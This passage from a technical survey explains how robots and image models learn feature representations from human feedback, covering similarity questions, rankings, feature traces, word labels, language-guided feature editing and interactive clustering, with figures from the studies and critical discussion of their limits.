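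The feature error was about half that of a random embedding. Preference accuracy also improved, but by much less than in the simulations, and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.025, against p < 0.0001 for the feature error). When the researchers trained φ on nine people's similarity answers and tested it on the tenth person's preferences, the result was almost the same (p = 0.043), so a new user could benefit from φ without answering any similarity questions.

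However, the random embedding in this study used no human answers, while SIRL used 1,000. The improvement shows that real similarity answers contain useful information about features, but not that they were a better use of the participants' time than another 1,000 preferences would have been. Only the simulations compared the two with equal budgets.

Some participants found the display misleading. It showed a three-dimensional scene on a flat screen, and their judgment of which paths were alike changed with the viewpoint. The researchers drew the path of the robot's hand, which made comparison easier, but a line that looks close to the table from one angle can look far from it from another.

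Participants also struggled to trade off the two features. If one path matches a second in height and a third in distance from the laptop, which one it is more similar to depends on how much weight the person gives each feature. People who weight the features differently give conflicting answers, and pooling their answers forces φ into a compromise. The learned embedding may also have mixed the two features. Bobu and colleagues take it as a hint of this that SIRL did slightly better for the six participants whose wishes involved both.

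The most serious limitation is that the researchers named both features to the participants in advance. The study therefore shows that φ can recover two features people already have in mind, but not that it can discover unspoken ones. This matters because one reason for asking similarity questions is that people may not be able to list what they attend to. Bobu and colleagues admit that they "almost 'engineered'" their participants' internal representation, and would prefer to study people who already know a robot and have everyday tasks for it.

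They also suggest that a learner might give less weight to slow answers, since response times varied a lot between triplets. It could also choose later triplets using its current estimate of the features, so that fewer things change at once and the person has less to trade off.

### Spending preferences on the representation

People can more easily decide what matters in a comparison when they know its purpose. Representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL) therefore asks people for preferences and uses them to train the embedding φ rather than the reward R. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAPL for robots that see through cameras, and *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to real robots.

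The person ranks three videos, say i above j above k. RAPL treats this as a similarity answer: j is more like i than k is. It then starts from an image encoder that someone has already trained on ordinary pictures, and adjusts it to make such answers as probable as possible under the formula

$$P(j \text{ closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative distance in place of reward. If j is at distance 1 from i and k is at distance 3, the probability is 88%.

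The distance d has to compare whole videos. RAPL embeds every frame and uses optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to those of another so that the total distance between matched embeddings is as small as possible. Two videos are close if each frame of one can be matched to a similar frame of the other. The distance doesn't depend on when the frames occur, so playing a video backwards doesn't change its distance to any other video. RAPL can therefore miss a preference about the order of events unless single frames reveal that order.

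Each frame of the robot's video gets a higher reward the better it matches a demonstration that the user likes. This method doesn't need a separate reward network trained on preferences, so all the preference data can be used to train φ.

People in RAPL give ordinary output feedback, so φ will learn nothing about features that don't affect what they currently want, such as distance from the laptop when the mug is empty. Treating a ranking as a similarity answer can also fail, because two behaviors may rank badly for unrelated reasons, as when one robot squashes a bag of chips and another never reaches it. SIRL's question could reveal that difference, while a ranking only orders the two. RAPL is therefore better suited to learning one known task than to learning a representation that must serve changing wishes.

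Tian and colleagues tested RAPL in simulation with an arm that had to push objects together into a goal area. With 150 rankings from a simulated person, the robot succeeded about 70% of the time, about as often as one that optimised the true reward. A reward network trained directly on the same rankings reached at most about 10%, and giving it 300 rankings improved it only slightly. RAPL still reached about 58% with 50 rankings and 45% with 25. Maps of which image regions affected the embedding suggest a reason for the difference. The reward network relied on the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL relied on the objects and the goal area. When they applied the rewards to a different make of arm, RAPL's again agreed best with the true reward.

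The researchers also tried the same matching reward with several image encoders that no person had tuned, and it did poorly with all of them, so matching alone doesn't explain RAPL's success. The comparison with the reward network was uneven, because RAPL had ten expert demonstrations to match as well as the 150 rankings. Any count of the human effort RAPL requires should include those demonstrations. In a simpler simulated environment, the ordinary reward network was competitive with RAPL.

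In the three real-robot tasks, the user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl, and hold a bag of chips by its edges. The user ranked 20 examples for each task. RAPL trained φ on these rankings and then produced 200 of its own, which the researchers used to adjust the robot's behaviour. The scores below are the share of 15 attempts in which the robot behaved as the user wished.

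| Task | Before adjustment | 100 rankings labelled by hand | RAPL, 20 rankings | Reward network, 20 rankings | Reward network, 60 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bag of chips | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The claim that RAPL needs a fifth as much real preference data is based on comparing RAPL trained on 20 rankings with the reward network trained on 100, which the researchers labelled by hand. Both averaged 0.67 over the three tasks, although RAPL was worse with the fork. The saving would be useful, since collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. But each score comes from only 15 attempts, so one attempt changes it by 0.07, and differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The gap between RAPL and the reward network trained on the same 20 rankings is larger and appears in all three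 tasks.

### Retraining image models on human judgments

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of training to general image models, using far more answers. In its dataset, NIGHTS, a person sees a reference image and two variations and says which is closer to the reference. An image generator made all three from the same category name, so they usually show the same kind of thing and differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The researchers wanted judgments that are almost automatic and that everyone shares, so they filtered out ambiguous cases, leaving about 20,000 triplets.

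They then tuned existing image models on these answers to produce DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look. It predicted the human choice 96% of the time. This accuracy is partly due to the filtering, which removed questions people disagreed on and so raised the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach given human disagreement.

A measure of similarity is useful for tasks such as image search, but tuning an embedding for similarity may not improve it for other purposes. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, tested this on six image models or combinations of models, including CLIP, which learns from images with captions, and DINO and DINOv2, which learn from images alone.

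A NIGHTS question has a reference image, which serves as the loss's only anchor. Distances from it are cosine distances, which depend on the angle between two embeddings. The loss is zero once the rejected image is at least 0.05 further from the reference than the chosen one. If the chosen image is at 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.32, the loss is 0.03. Sundaram and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on 13,900 triplets, froze the resulting model and compared it with the original on later tasks.

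| Later task | Effect of tuning on NIGHTS | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Lower error in 35 of 36 comparisons | DINOv2's average error on one test fell from 1.18 objects to 0.84 |
| Finding the same garment in another photograph | Better for all six models | CLIP's first result was right 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6% |
| Marking which pixels belong to which object | Better in 16 of 20 comparisons | DINO's overlap with the correct regions on one test rose from 0.34 to 0.39 |
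| Estimating depth | Better in 27 of 36 comparisons | DINO improved on most measures |
| Classifying natural images | Worse in 35 of 42 comparisons | DINOv2's accuracy on one test fell from 95.9% to 89.7% |

Training on the similarity answers improved counting, although nobody asked the participants to count. Many NIGHTS triplets contain different numbers of objects, and people seem to consider number when they judge whether two images are alike. The model thus learned a feature that the question didn't mention, as Bobu and colleagues had hoped robots would from similarity questions.

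The losses in classification may have the same cause. On their project page, Sundaram and colleagues mention tests on species of flowers and breeds of pets, where different categories can look very similar. If people judge photographs of two flower species to be similar, tuning moves them closer together, which makes them harder for a classifier to separate. This is the team's hypothesis, and they also suggest that judgments about broader categories might suit classification better.

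Tuned models can still help with classification indirectly. Sundaram and colleagues used them to find three labelled images similar to a new one, then showed all four images to a model that handles both pictures and text. That model classified the new image more accurately than it did with examples found using the original embeddings, even for medical images and scenes from computer games.

### When human judgments damage an embedding

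The effect of tuning depends on the level of detail in the question. Sundaram and colleagues repeated the tuning with equal numbers of triplets from sources other than NIGHTS. Counting and garment search changed little after tuning on answers about blurred or otherwise distorted image patches, or on triplets built from category labels, with two images from one category and one from another. The gains from NIGHTS therefore did not come simply from extra training on triplets. Answers from THINGS, a large collection of odd-one-out judgments about objects, made performance on both tasks worse. A THINGS triplet might show an aeroplane, an elephant and a football, so the answer concerns broad categories and gives almost no information about pose, layout or number.

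Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, had already used THINGS without this damage. They left the image model unchanged and learned a linear map W that rearranges its embedding. Fitting W to the human answers with only a general penalty on large weights lowered performance on later tasks.

They traced the harm to the embedding's local structure. Of the 50,000 photographs they checked, only 12.2% kept the same nearest neighbour after the change. This makes sense if the triplets concern aeroplanes and elephants, because the loss can then stay low however much W rearranges the cat breeds.

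Their solution, called gLocal, minimises three terms together:

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - cI \rVert^2$$

The first term is low when the embedding predicts which image people called the odd one out. The second is low when images keep the neighbours they had before. The third grows as W moves away from cI, which would only rescale the original embedding uniformly. β and λ set the relative weights of the terms. With all three terms, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour, and the embedding agreed with human judgments only slightly less than when the researchers fitted W to the human answers without protecting local structure.

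The gLocal embeddings were better than the originals at learning new categories from a few examples and at detecting anomalies, such as a picture that isn't a cat among pictures that are. Human answers about broad categories can therefore improve an embedding if the training also preserves the details those answers don't cover. Sundaram and colleagues had no term in their loss to preserve those details, which may partly explain why training on THINGS hurt performance in their experiments, though they also tested different tasks.

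Longer tuning can reduce the benefit even when the questions are suitable. On garment search, the benefit of tuning on NIGHTS rose quickly and then declined after about 1,000 training steps, although the tuned model still outperformed the original. Accuracy on held-out human judgments might not reveal this decline, so a designer also needs to measure performance on a later task during training.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

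Choosing between broad and detailed judgments matters less if one method can serve several levels of abstraction at once. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) aimed at this with AligNet, which first trains a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgments and then transfers the teacher's structure to other image models. AligNet concentrates on meaning rather than low-level appearance, but the tuning did not noticeably damage the models' judgments about small distorted patches, where the paper reports very small changes, most of them improvements.

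AligNet still gives each image a fixed position. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) lets the similarity between images depend on a context image. This improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%, and it also helped with models tuned with AligNet.

Another approach uses the human answers before the main training rather than after it. In *Beginning With You*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NIGHTS to set the starting weights of CLIP's image encoder, then trained it on captioned images. They report improvements across 29 classification tests and two retrieval tests, without tuning the model for any of them. Sundaram and colleagues had found that tuning on the same dataset after the main training mostly hurt the classification of natural images. Perhaps the later training on captions restores distinctions that the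 similarity answers blur, but the two studies used different training data and tests, so the order of training may not fully explain the difference.

*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) used tuned image models to work out what people were looking at from recordings of their brain activity.

Improving an image model's classification does not always bring it closer to human perception, so these answers may still be needed. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation, which usually improve classification, all reduced vision transformers' agreement with human perception. That study used people's ratings of distorted images, however, and the result may differ for judgments about objects.

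Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, examined human similarity judgments for 1,854 objects. They removed the labels and tried to match each object in the human data to the same object in a model's embedding, using only the distances between objects within each. For CLIP models, up to about 20% of objects were matched correctly, compared with about 0.05% by chance. Models trained on images alone, without labels or captions, matched individual objects no better than chance, although they did match broad categories, such as animals, better than chance. Models that learn without language therefore seem to have the most to gain from human answers about fine distinctions.

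Similarity training might also make a model easier to inspect. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, showed people what activates a feature and asked them to predict where it would activate in a new image. The sparse autoencoder features they tested were harder to predict in self-supervised and general-purpose models than in models trained on labels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that features were easier for people to interpret in models that agreed more with human judgments about broad categories. Agreement about which parts of an image to look at was not significantly related to interpretability. The reported p-values imply that only about six models were compared, and a correlation between models doesn't establish that tuning one on similarity answers would make its features clearer.

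In 2025, Bobu developed a robotics method with Forsey-Smerek and Shah that uses more explicit questions, each about one named feature. This avoids the trade-off that troubled SIRL's participants, but someone has to know which feature to ask about.

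## Teaching one feature at a time

One way to find out which feature to ask about is to wait until a person objects to something the robot does. Suppose the robot carries a full mug over the laptop and the owner pushes its arm aside. If the robot already represents distance from the laptop, it can give that feature more weight. If it represents only the mug's height and tilt, no choice of weights will explain the push. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, designed a procedure for robots that lack the feature they need:

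1. The robot carries out a task, and the person pushes its arm to correct it.
2. The robot checks whether its features can explain the push. If they can, it only adjusts their weights.
3. If they can't, the robot asks for several feature traces, along which the missing feature steadily decreases.
4. The robot trains a small neural network whose output falls along every trace.
5. It adds this network to its features with a weight of zero, uses the original push to adjust the weight, and plans a new path.

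For step 2, the robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on its known features. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give the formula

$$\hat{\beta} \propto \frac{1}{\lVert a_H \rVert^2 - \lVert a_H^* \rVert^2}$$

where a_H is the person's push, a_H* is the smallest equivalent push, and β̂ is the robot's confidence that its features are sufficient. Suppose the owner pushes sideways with a strength of 5, and a push of 1 would have changed height and tilt just as much. The confidence is then proportional to 1/(25 − 1), or about 0.04. If the owner had pushed downwards and the smallest equivalent push were 4.9, it would be proportional to 1/(25 − 24.01), or about 1. A clumsy push would also lower the confidence, so the robot could end up asking for a feature it already has.

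### What a trace tells the robot

To teach the laptop feature, the person holds the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is highest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The method assumes that the feature never increases along the way, and that it starts near 1 and ends near 0. If a trace has to start or end at a value in between, the person can rate the feature at that point from 0 to 10. Bobu and colleagues don't ask for a number at every state, because people are unreliable at giving precise values and the robot would need many of them.

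The first assumption only has to hold roughly, because the robot fits the order of the states with the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows for mistakes. The feature's value replaces the reward in the formula, and training makes the order of the states in each trace as probable as possible. This alone would not put different traces on the same scale. The network could give one trace values from 5 down to 3 and another values from 2 down to 0, and both would be in order. A second part of the loss therefore treats any two starting states as equally likely to have the higher value, and does the same for any two end states. This encourages all traces to start at about the same value and end at about the same value.

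A trace of 20 states contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ordered pairs. Ten such traces provide 1,900, plus 45 pairs of starting states and 45 pairs of end states. The pairs within each trace are far from independent, because the 19 comparisons between neighbouring states imply the other 171, and all 190 come from a single movement of the arm. Recording the same movement at 40 states instead of 20 would raise the count to 780 but add almost no information. If the arm also sinks as it moves away from the laptop, all 190 pairs fit height just as well as they fit closeness to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues therefore advise starting at different heights and moving away in all directions.

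A trace does not show whether being near the laptop is good or bad. It ranks the moments of a single behaviour only by the feature, although Kaufmann and colleagues liken traces to preferences between those moments. The robot has to learn from the push that the owner wants more distance.

### Experiments with traces

Bobu and colleagues first collected traces from an expert who knew how the algorithm worked. The expert taught a real robot arm six features, and the researchers tested each learned feature on 10,000 states across the arm's reach. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to the laptop. The hardest feature penalised being above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. The network learned the general shape of this feature from ten traces but missed the detail.

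The researchers helped the robot learn these features by ruling out part of the input as irrelevant beforehand. They gave the network only positions for most features and only orientations for keeping the cup upright, because the two were correlated in the data and training on both together was difficult.

They then tested whether the features improved the reward. The robot knew two features and lacked a third. They compared teaching it the third feature with traces to learning a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. At every amount of data, traces gave a more accurate reward than the same number of demonstrations, even though the demonstrations were longer and so contained more states. This is likely because a good demonstration never goes above the laptop, while a trace starts there.

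In the user study, 12 people from the campus community taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out using the real robot. All had a technical background. After practising on one feature, each person gave ten traces for each of three more: height above the table, closeness to the laptop, and closeness to a person, which counts for more in front of the person than at their side. The resulting features had errors much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. The difference from the expert was not significant (p = 0.096), but with 12 people this doesn't show that novices teach as well as experts. Several participants blamed the mouse, and one wrote, "I know what it wants, but the interface makes it difficult."

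Adding one novice-taught feature to two known ones gave a better reward than learning from demonstrations, even though an expert had given the demonstrations on the real robot. When the robot had to learn every feature from novices' traces, that advantage was no longer reliable. The expert's traces kept an advantage when the reward depended on two or three features, so the lower quality of the novices' traces probably explains the loss. Errors in several features can add up, and the robot had no accurate features to rely on.

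Bobu and colleagues also told participants which features to teach. In the intended use, people would have to work out for themselves what had bothered them. The researchers argue that someone who has just pushed the robot arm should know why, but they did not test this.

### Labelling words

Text classifiers offered an earlier and simpler way to teach single features, because each word in a document can serve as a feature. An editor who wants news about Hurricane Mitch can label articles as relevant or irrelevant, and can also say that the word "Mitch" matters. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) timed eight people doing both. They averaged 2.8 seconds per word and 14.3 seconds per document.

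The researchers compared these answers with the 20 most informative words, calculated from a fully labelled collection. Of the words people marked as relevant, 58% were on that list, and people found 65% of the list. The corresponding figures for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents were 35% and 38%. One participant could not reliably tell articles about company earnings from articles about acquisitions, yet missed only six of the 20 words. But people can misjudge a word when they see it without context. Another participant rejected "ct" because they didn't realise it stood for cents until they read the documents.

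The classifier used the answers by multiplying the values of the marked words by ten and leaving the others unchanged, so it relied more on the marked words but could still learn from words that people had overlooked. With seven labelled documents, this raised its score for Hurricane Mitch from 0.04 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and its score for company earnings from 0.61 to 0.73. These comparisons used the same number of documents but did not equalise the time people spent. Each round could include up to ten words, and judging ten words takes about 28 seconds, twice as long as judging a document.

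Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, compared labelling words with labelling documents, taking into account the time each took. Their annotators assigned words to categories, for example "nhl" to hockey rather than baseball. The classifier then learned to put about 90% of the unlabelled documents containing "nhl" in the hockey category, and in the process picked up other words that often appear with it. When the task was to tell discussions of IBM computers from those of Macs, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%. Across all their tests, labelling a word was 3.7 times as fast as labelling a document. Only three people took part, and one had trouble choosing words, possibly because they didn't know the topics well enough.

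These savings depend on features that people can recognise at a glance. An annotator understands the word "hockey" but not the 43rd number in a robot's description of its surroundings. Someone also has to choose which words to show. Raghavan and colleagues chose many of theirs using labels for the whole collection, which a new project would not have. Druck and colleagues used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and needs no labels.

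### Stating features in a sentence

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose state consists of 19 numbers, including the positions of its hand, the table, the laptop and a person. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of the 19 are relevant. The robot then learns a reward from demonstrations, with a penalty if the reward changes when random noise alters an irrelevant number.

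The penalty discourages the robot from using those numbers without forbidding it. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting them to zero. This worked with perfect masks but did poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because the robot could not recover a number that the model had wrongly excluded. Raghavan and colleagues had kept unmarked words available for the same reason. A method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as the method with the penalty.

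People often leave out part of what they mean. If someone only says "Stay away", a language model can compare their demonstration with the shortest path and infer what they were avoiding. In one test, half the instructions left out which of three objects was meant, and the other half, such as "Table", left out whether to stay close or keep away. The model's suggestions included the right instruction 76% of the time. A single guess would be right a third of the time for the first kind and half the time for the second, so the model did use the demonstrations. Clarifying the instructions made the masks more precise, but they still missed about 12% of the relevant numbers. The researchers generated the vague instructions with a program, and real ones may be vague in other ways.

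A mask can only select from what the robot already measures. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to add new features. The model compares a person's demonstration with the robot's own path, proposes the feature that best explains the difference, and writes a function to compute it. The person only has to demonstrate the task, which helps because people find it hard to list everything that matters. The robot repeats the process until its behaviour matches the demonstration. In the simulations, however, the researchers decided when to stop by comparing the paths on the true features, which a robot in someone's home would not have.

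FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, works from typed corrections instead. Its language model adds, generalises and masks features in three separate steps. Separating the steps made the results more consistent. In the simplest case, which required adding one feature, FLEX scored 1.00, while the model scored 0.64 when asked for a complete new feature set in one step.

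Twelve people, five of them new to robots, each gave FLEX and two simpler methods five corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding their intent, but not for ease of use. The researchers had chosen the preferences and displayed the path the robot should take, so participants only had to describe the difference. The preferences were also common sense: keep coffee away from electronics, a candle away from paper, and a bowling ball away from glass. According to the paper, FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If someone wants the mug kept away from one treasured book, the robot might start avoiding everything made of paper.

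### What the person has to know

Traces and typed corrections both require the person to know which feature is missing. This is easy when a mug passes over a laptop, but harder when a movement makes someone uncomfortable. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature that people may not know how to teach. Having a language model propose the feature helps only if its proposal matches what bothered the person.

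The person must also be able to isolate the feature. A trace can separate closeness to the laptop from height because the arm can move away from the laptop at any height. Speed near objects is harder to teach this way, and so are features that jump from one value to another, such as whether the robot has crossed a boundary. Spoken or written feedback has a similar problem when one complaint covers several things.

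Whether a trace or a sentence works better depends on the feature. People need many words to say exactly how much more space they want in front of them than at their side, but they can show it by moving the robot's arm. "Electronics" is easy to say but hard to trace, because moving the arm away from a laptop teaches the robot nothing about phones. A sentence can also carry over to new situations more easily. Code that measures the distance to a laptop works wherever the laptop is, whereas Bobu and colleagues collected 40 traces instead of 20 when they wanted the feature to work for a laptop in a new position.

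Answering similarity questions requires none of this, but every dimension of the resulting embedding can mix height with distance from the laptop. A feature taught by traces is a single network with a known purpose, so a designer can check its output against physical measurements and retrain it without changing the other features. However, someone has to think of the feature first. Similarity judgments don't have this limit. Training on the image comparisons people made for NIGHTS improved models' counting, though nobody had listed number as a feature.

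## Asking which items belong together

People can group items without saying what the members of a group have in common. In a same-cluster question, a person sees two items and says whether they belong to the same group, or cluster. The learner can also propose a complete set of groups, and the person can ask it to split a group that mixes different things or merge two groups that belong together.

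A similarity answer concerns only the three items shown, but a same-cluster answer can also settle pairs the learner didn't ask about. If A and B belong together, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. A learner therefore needs only m − 1 well-chosen questions to establish that m items form one group, which settles all m(m − 1)/2 pairs. For 50 items, 49 answers settle 1,225 pairs. Once the learner has two groups of 50, a single "no" about one item from each group settles all 2,500 pairs between the groups.

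The simplest procedure compares each new item with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if every answer is "no". With n items and k groups, this takes at most about nk questions. Mazumdar and Saha note in *Query Complexity of Clustering with Side Information* (2017) that no method using only these answers can improve on the order of nk questions. For 10,000 items in 20 groups, nk is 200,000 questions, which would take about 556 hours at ten seconds each.

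### What an embedding saves

A learner usually has some other information, such as the distances in a pretrained embedding. Mazumdar and Saha represent this as a similarity matrix, a table with a score for every pair of items. They assume that scores for pairs in the same group come from one probability distribution, f₊, and scores for all other pairs from another, f₋. The squared Hellinger divergence measures how different the two distributions are:

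$$H^2 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\sqrt{f_+(i)} - \sqrt{f_-(i)}\right)^2$$

The sum runs over the possible scores i. H² is 0 if the distributions are identical, which makes the scores useless, and 1 if no score can occur in both. For example, if the only scores are "close" and "far", and an embedding puts 83% of same-group pairs and 17% of other pairs close together, H² is about 0.25.

Mazumdar and Saha prove that such a matrix reduces the number of questions from order nk to order k² log n / H². For n = 10,000, k = 20 and H² = 0.25, that is about 15,000 questions (400 × 9.21 / 0.25) instead of 200,000. Both figures leave out constant factors, so the saving is approximate. They also prove that a learner needs nearly this many questions, but only when H² is at most 1/18, so a better method might need fewer in this example.

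In the formula, log n / H² is about 37, so people confirm roughly 37 members of each of the 20 groups, answering up to 20 questions for each one. The embedding can then be used to place the remaining items by comparing them with all the confirmed members, because errors in individual scores average out. The number of questions therefore depends mainly on the number of groups, and doubling the collection to 20,000 items adds only about 1,100.

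The saving disappears if the embedding is poor or there are many groups. With an embedding that puts 60% of same-group pairs and 40% of other pairs close together, H² is about 0.02 and the formula gives 182,000 questions. With the better embedding but more than about 270 groups, the formula gives more than nk questions.

The proof also assumes that the scores are independent, but an embedding's errors are not. If an embedding of mug paths ignores distance from the laptop, it will misjudge every pair of paths that differ only in that distance, and averaging won't correct the error. So it makes sense to combine human answers with a pretrained embedding when the embedding already contains some evidence of the right distinction. If it contains none, people's answers have to be used to change the embedding itself, for example through triplets with two items from one group and one from another.

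### Splitting and merging groups

When a reasonable grouping already exists, people may find it easier to look at whole groups and report what is wrong. *Local algorithms for interactive clustering* (Awasthi, Balcan and Voevodski, 2013) gives the example of a news site that groups its articles and uses the groups in several services. The site can't rearrange everything after each complaint, so the paper's algorithms change only the groups that the person mentions.

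The algorithm decides how to split a group, because the person would otherwise have to examine every item in it. It first builds a tree by starting with single items and repeatedly joining the two sets with the highest average similarity. To split a group, it finds the point in the tree where the group's items first divide and separates them there. A merge is harder because both groups may contain items that don't belong. The algorithm finds the deepest branch that holds at least a fraction η of each group, moves the two groups' items in that branch into a new group, and leaves the rest where they were.

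If every part of a true group is more similar on average to the rest of its group than to any part of another, each split is correct. A group that mixes three topics then needs exactly two split requests. The guarantee for merges is weaker. When η is more than one half, the algorithm needs at most

$$2(\delta_u + k)\log_{1/(1-\eta)} n$$

merge requests, where δᵤ is the number of extra pieces into which the true groups are scattered. For 300 items, 20 groups, 100 extra pieces and η = 0.9, the limit is about 590, so labelling every item by hand could be quicker. The method is more useful when the initial grouping is good.

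Awasthi and colleagues tested a simpler version of the split procedure on 20 groups of Google business listings that mixed different businesses. The simpler version split 19 groups correctly, compared with 13 for the best of three standard methods. One of those methods, which tends to produce parts of similar size, split only three correctly because it often put records of the same business on both sides.

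They also tested splits and merges together on posts from 20 newsgroups, with a program making the requests. In one test, they removed the most unusual posts, leaving about 200, and moved around 5% of those to the wrong groups. Correcting these roughly ten posts often took fewer than 100 requests. That is not very impressive, but the program chose its requests at random, and a person might choose better. When they left the unusual posts in, the algorithm sometimes never reached the right grouping and instead kept splitting off the same outliers and merging them back.

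A split request works only if the representation is already nearly right. Suppose the owner asks to split a group of paths that all carry the mug low, because some pass too close to the laptop. If the embedding stores only height, the algorithm will separate the very low paths from the slightly higher ones. The owner can reject the result, but another split request won't add distance from the laptop to the embedding.

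Interactive topic models give people more say in where to split. A topic model finds recurring themes in a set of documents and represents each as a ranked list of words. To split a topic, the user names "seed" words to move to a new one. Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019), in *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, measured how closely three such systems followed requests from a simulated user trying to improve the topics. On a scale where 1 means the system did exactly what the user asked, merges scored 0.99 to 1.00 and splits 0.79 to 0.93. The system that followed split requests least closely was the only one whose topics became more coherent on average after a split, but the changes were small compared with their variation between runs.

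Evidence from real users is more limited. *Semantic Concept Spaces* (2019) reports six 90-minute sessions in which experts refined a topic model. Most went through several rounds of changes, up to eight in half an hour, and said that after the first few they had a better idea of what the model would do. One complained that with an ordinary topic model, "you don't know what the machine learns." The sessions suggest that people can keep up this kind of work, but the experts may not have been able to predict the model as well as they thought. At eight rounds per half hour, 100 rounds would take more than six hours.

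### How a wrong answer spreads

Inferring some answers from earlier ones lets the learner ask fewer questions, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose records A, B and C all describe the same publication. Someone correctly says that A and B match, then wrongly says that B and C don't. The learner infers that A and C don't match either, so it never asks about them. One wrong answer has mislabeled two pairs, and the three labels are still consistent with each other.

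Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, show that the number of pairs a wrong answer separates depends on the order of the questions. The answers that join a group form a tree, and a wrong "no" cuts it into two parts, of a and b items, which wrongly separates a × b pairs. Cutting one item off a group of eight separates 7 pairs, while cutting the group in half separates 16. The safest order first compares one item, called the pivot, with all the others, so that each wrong answer cuts off a single item. In simulations with 100 matching items and 10% of answers wrong, the learner wrongly separated 17.4% of pairs when it used a pivot and 45.8% when it asked in random order. Asking about all 4,950 pairs, without inferring any answers from others, would have left 10% wrong.

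A wrong "yes" can do more damage. If it joins two complete groups of 50, it makes 2,500 pairs wrong. If items are placed one at a time using a pivot for each group, a wrong "yes" puts only one item in the wrong group, which makes 99 pairs wrong. *Almost Asymptotically Optimal Active Clustering Through Pairwise Observations* (2026) uses hospital records as an example where both mistakes are serious, since a wrong merge mixes up two patients and a wrong split scatters one patient's history.

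Asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer helps if their mistakes are independent. Asking one person again may not help, because someone who misread a pair is likely to misread it the same way. *Towards a Query-Optimal and Time-Efficient Algorithm for Clustering with a Faulty Oracle* (2021) therefore assumes that a repeated question always gets the same answer. One remedy, used in *Learning to Cluster via Same-Cluster Queries* (2021), is to ask whether a new item belongs with each of several members of a group and take the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. This takes five times as many questions, and it fails if something about the new item misleads the person every time.

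A learner can use split and merge requests without fully trusting any one of them. The learner in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) gives every possible grouping a weight. If a request is right with probability p, the learner multiplies the weights of the groupings that agree with it by p and the weights of the others by 1 − p. A wrong request makes the true grouping less likely but doesn't rule it out. With 20 groups chosen from a million candidates, the learner needs at most about 400 requests if all are correct. The main term of the paper's bound rises to about 750 when 90% are correct and to almost 14,000 when 60% are.

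However, each new proposal may look completely different from the last, so the person would have to reread everything. If any set of items could be a group, the guarantee is also worse than that of starting with every item separate and carrying out each merge the person requests, at least when the requests are correct. Letting the person specify exactly where to split doesn't improve the bounds.

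A simpler protection is to let people undo their changes. *A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* (Fang, Alqazlan and colleagues, 2023) points out that an earlier system overwrote the old model after every update, so one bad change could ruin a long session. The newer system keeps every version in a tree, and users can return to any of them and try a different merge or split.

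### Language models that answer the questions

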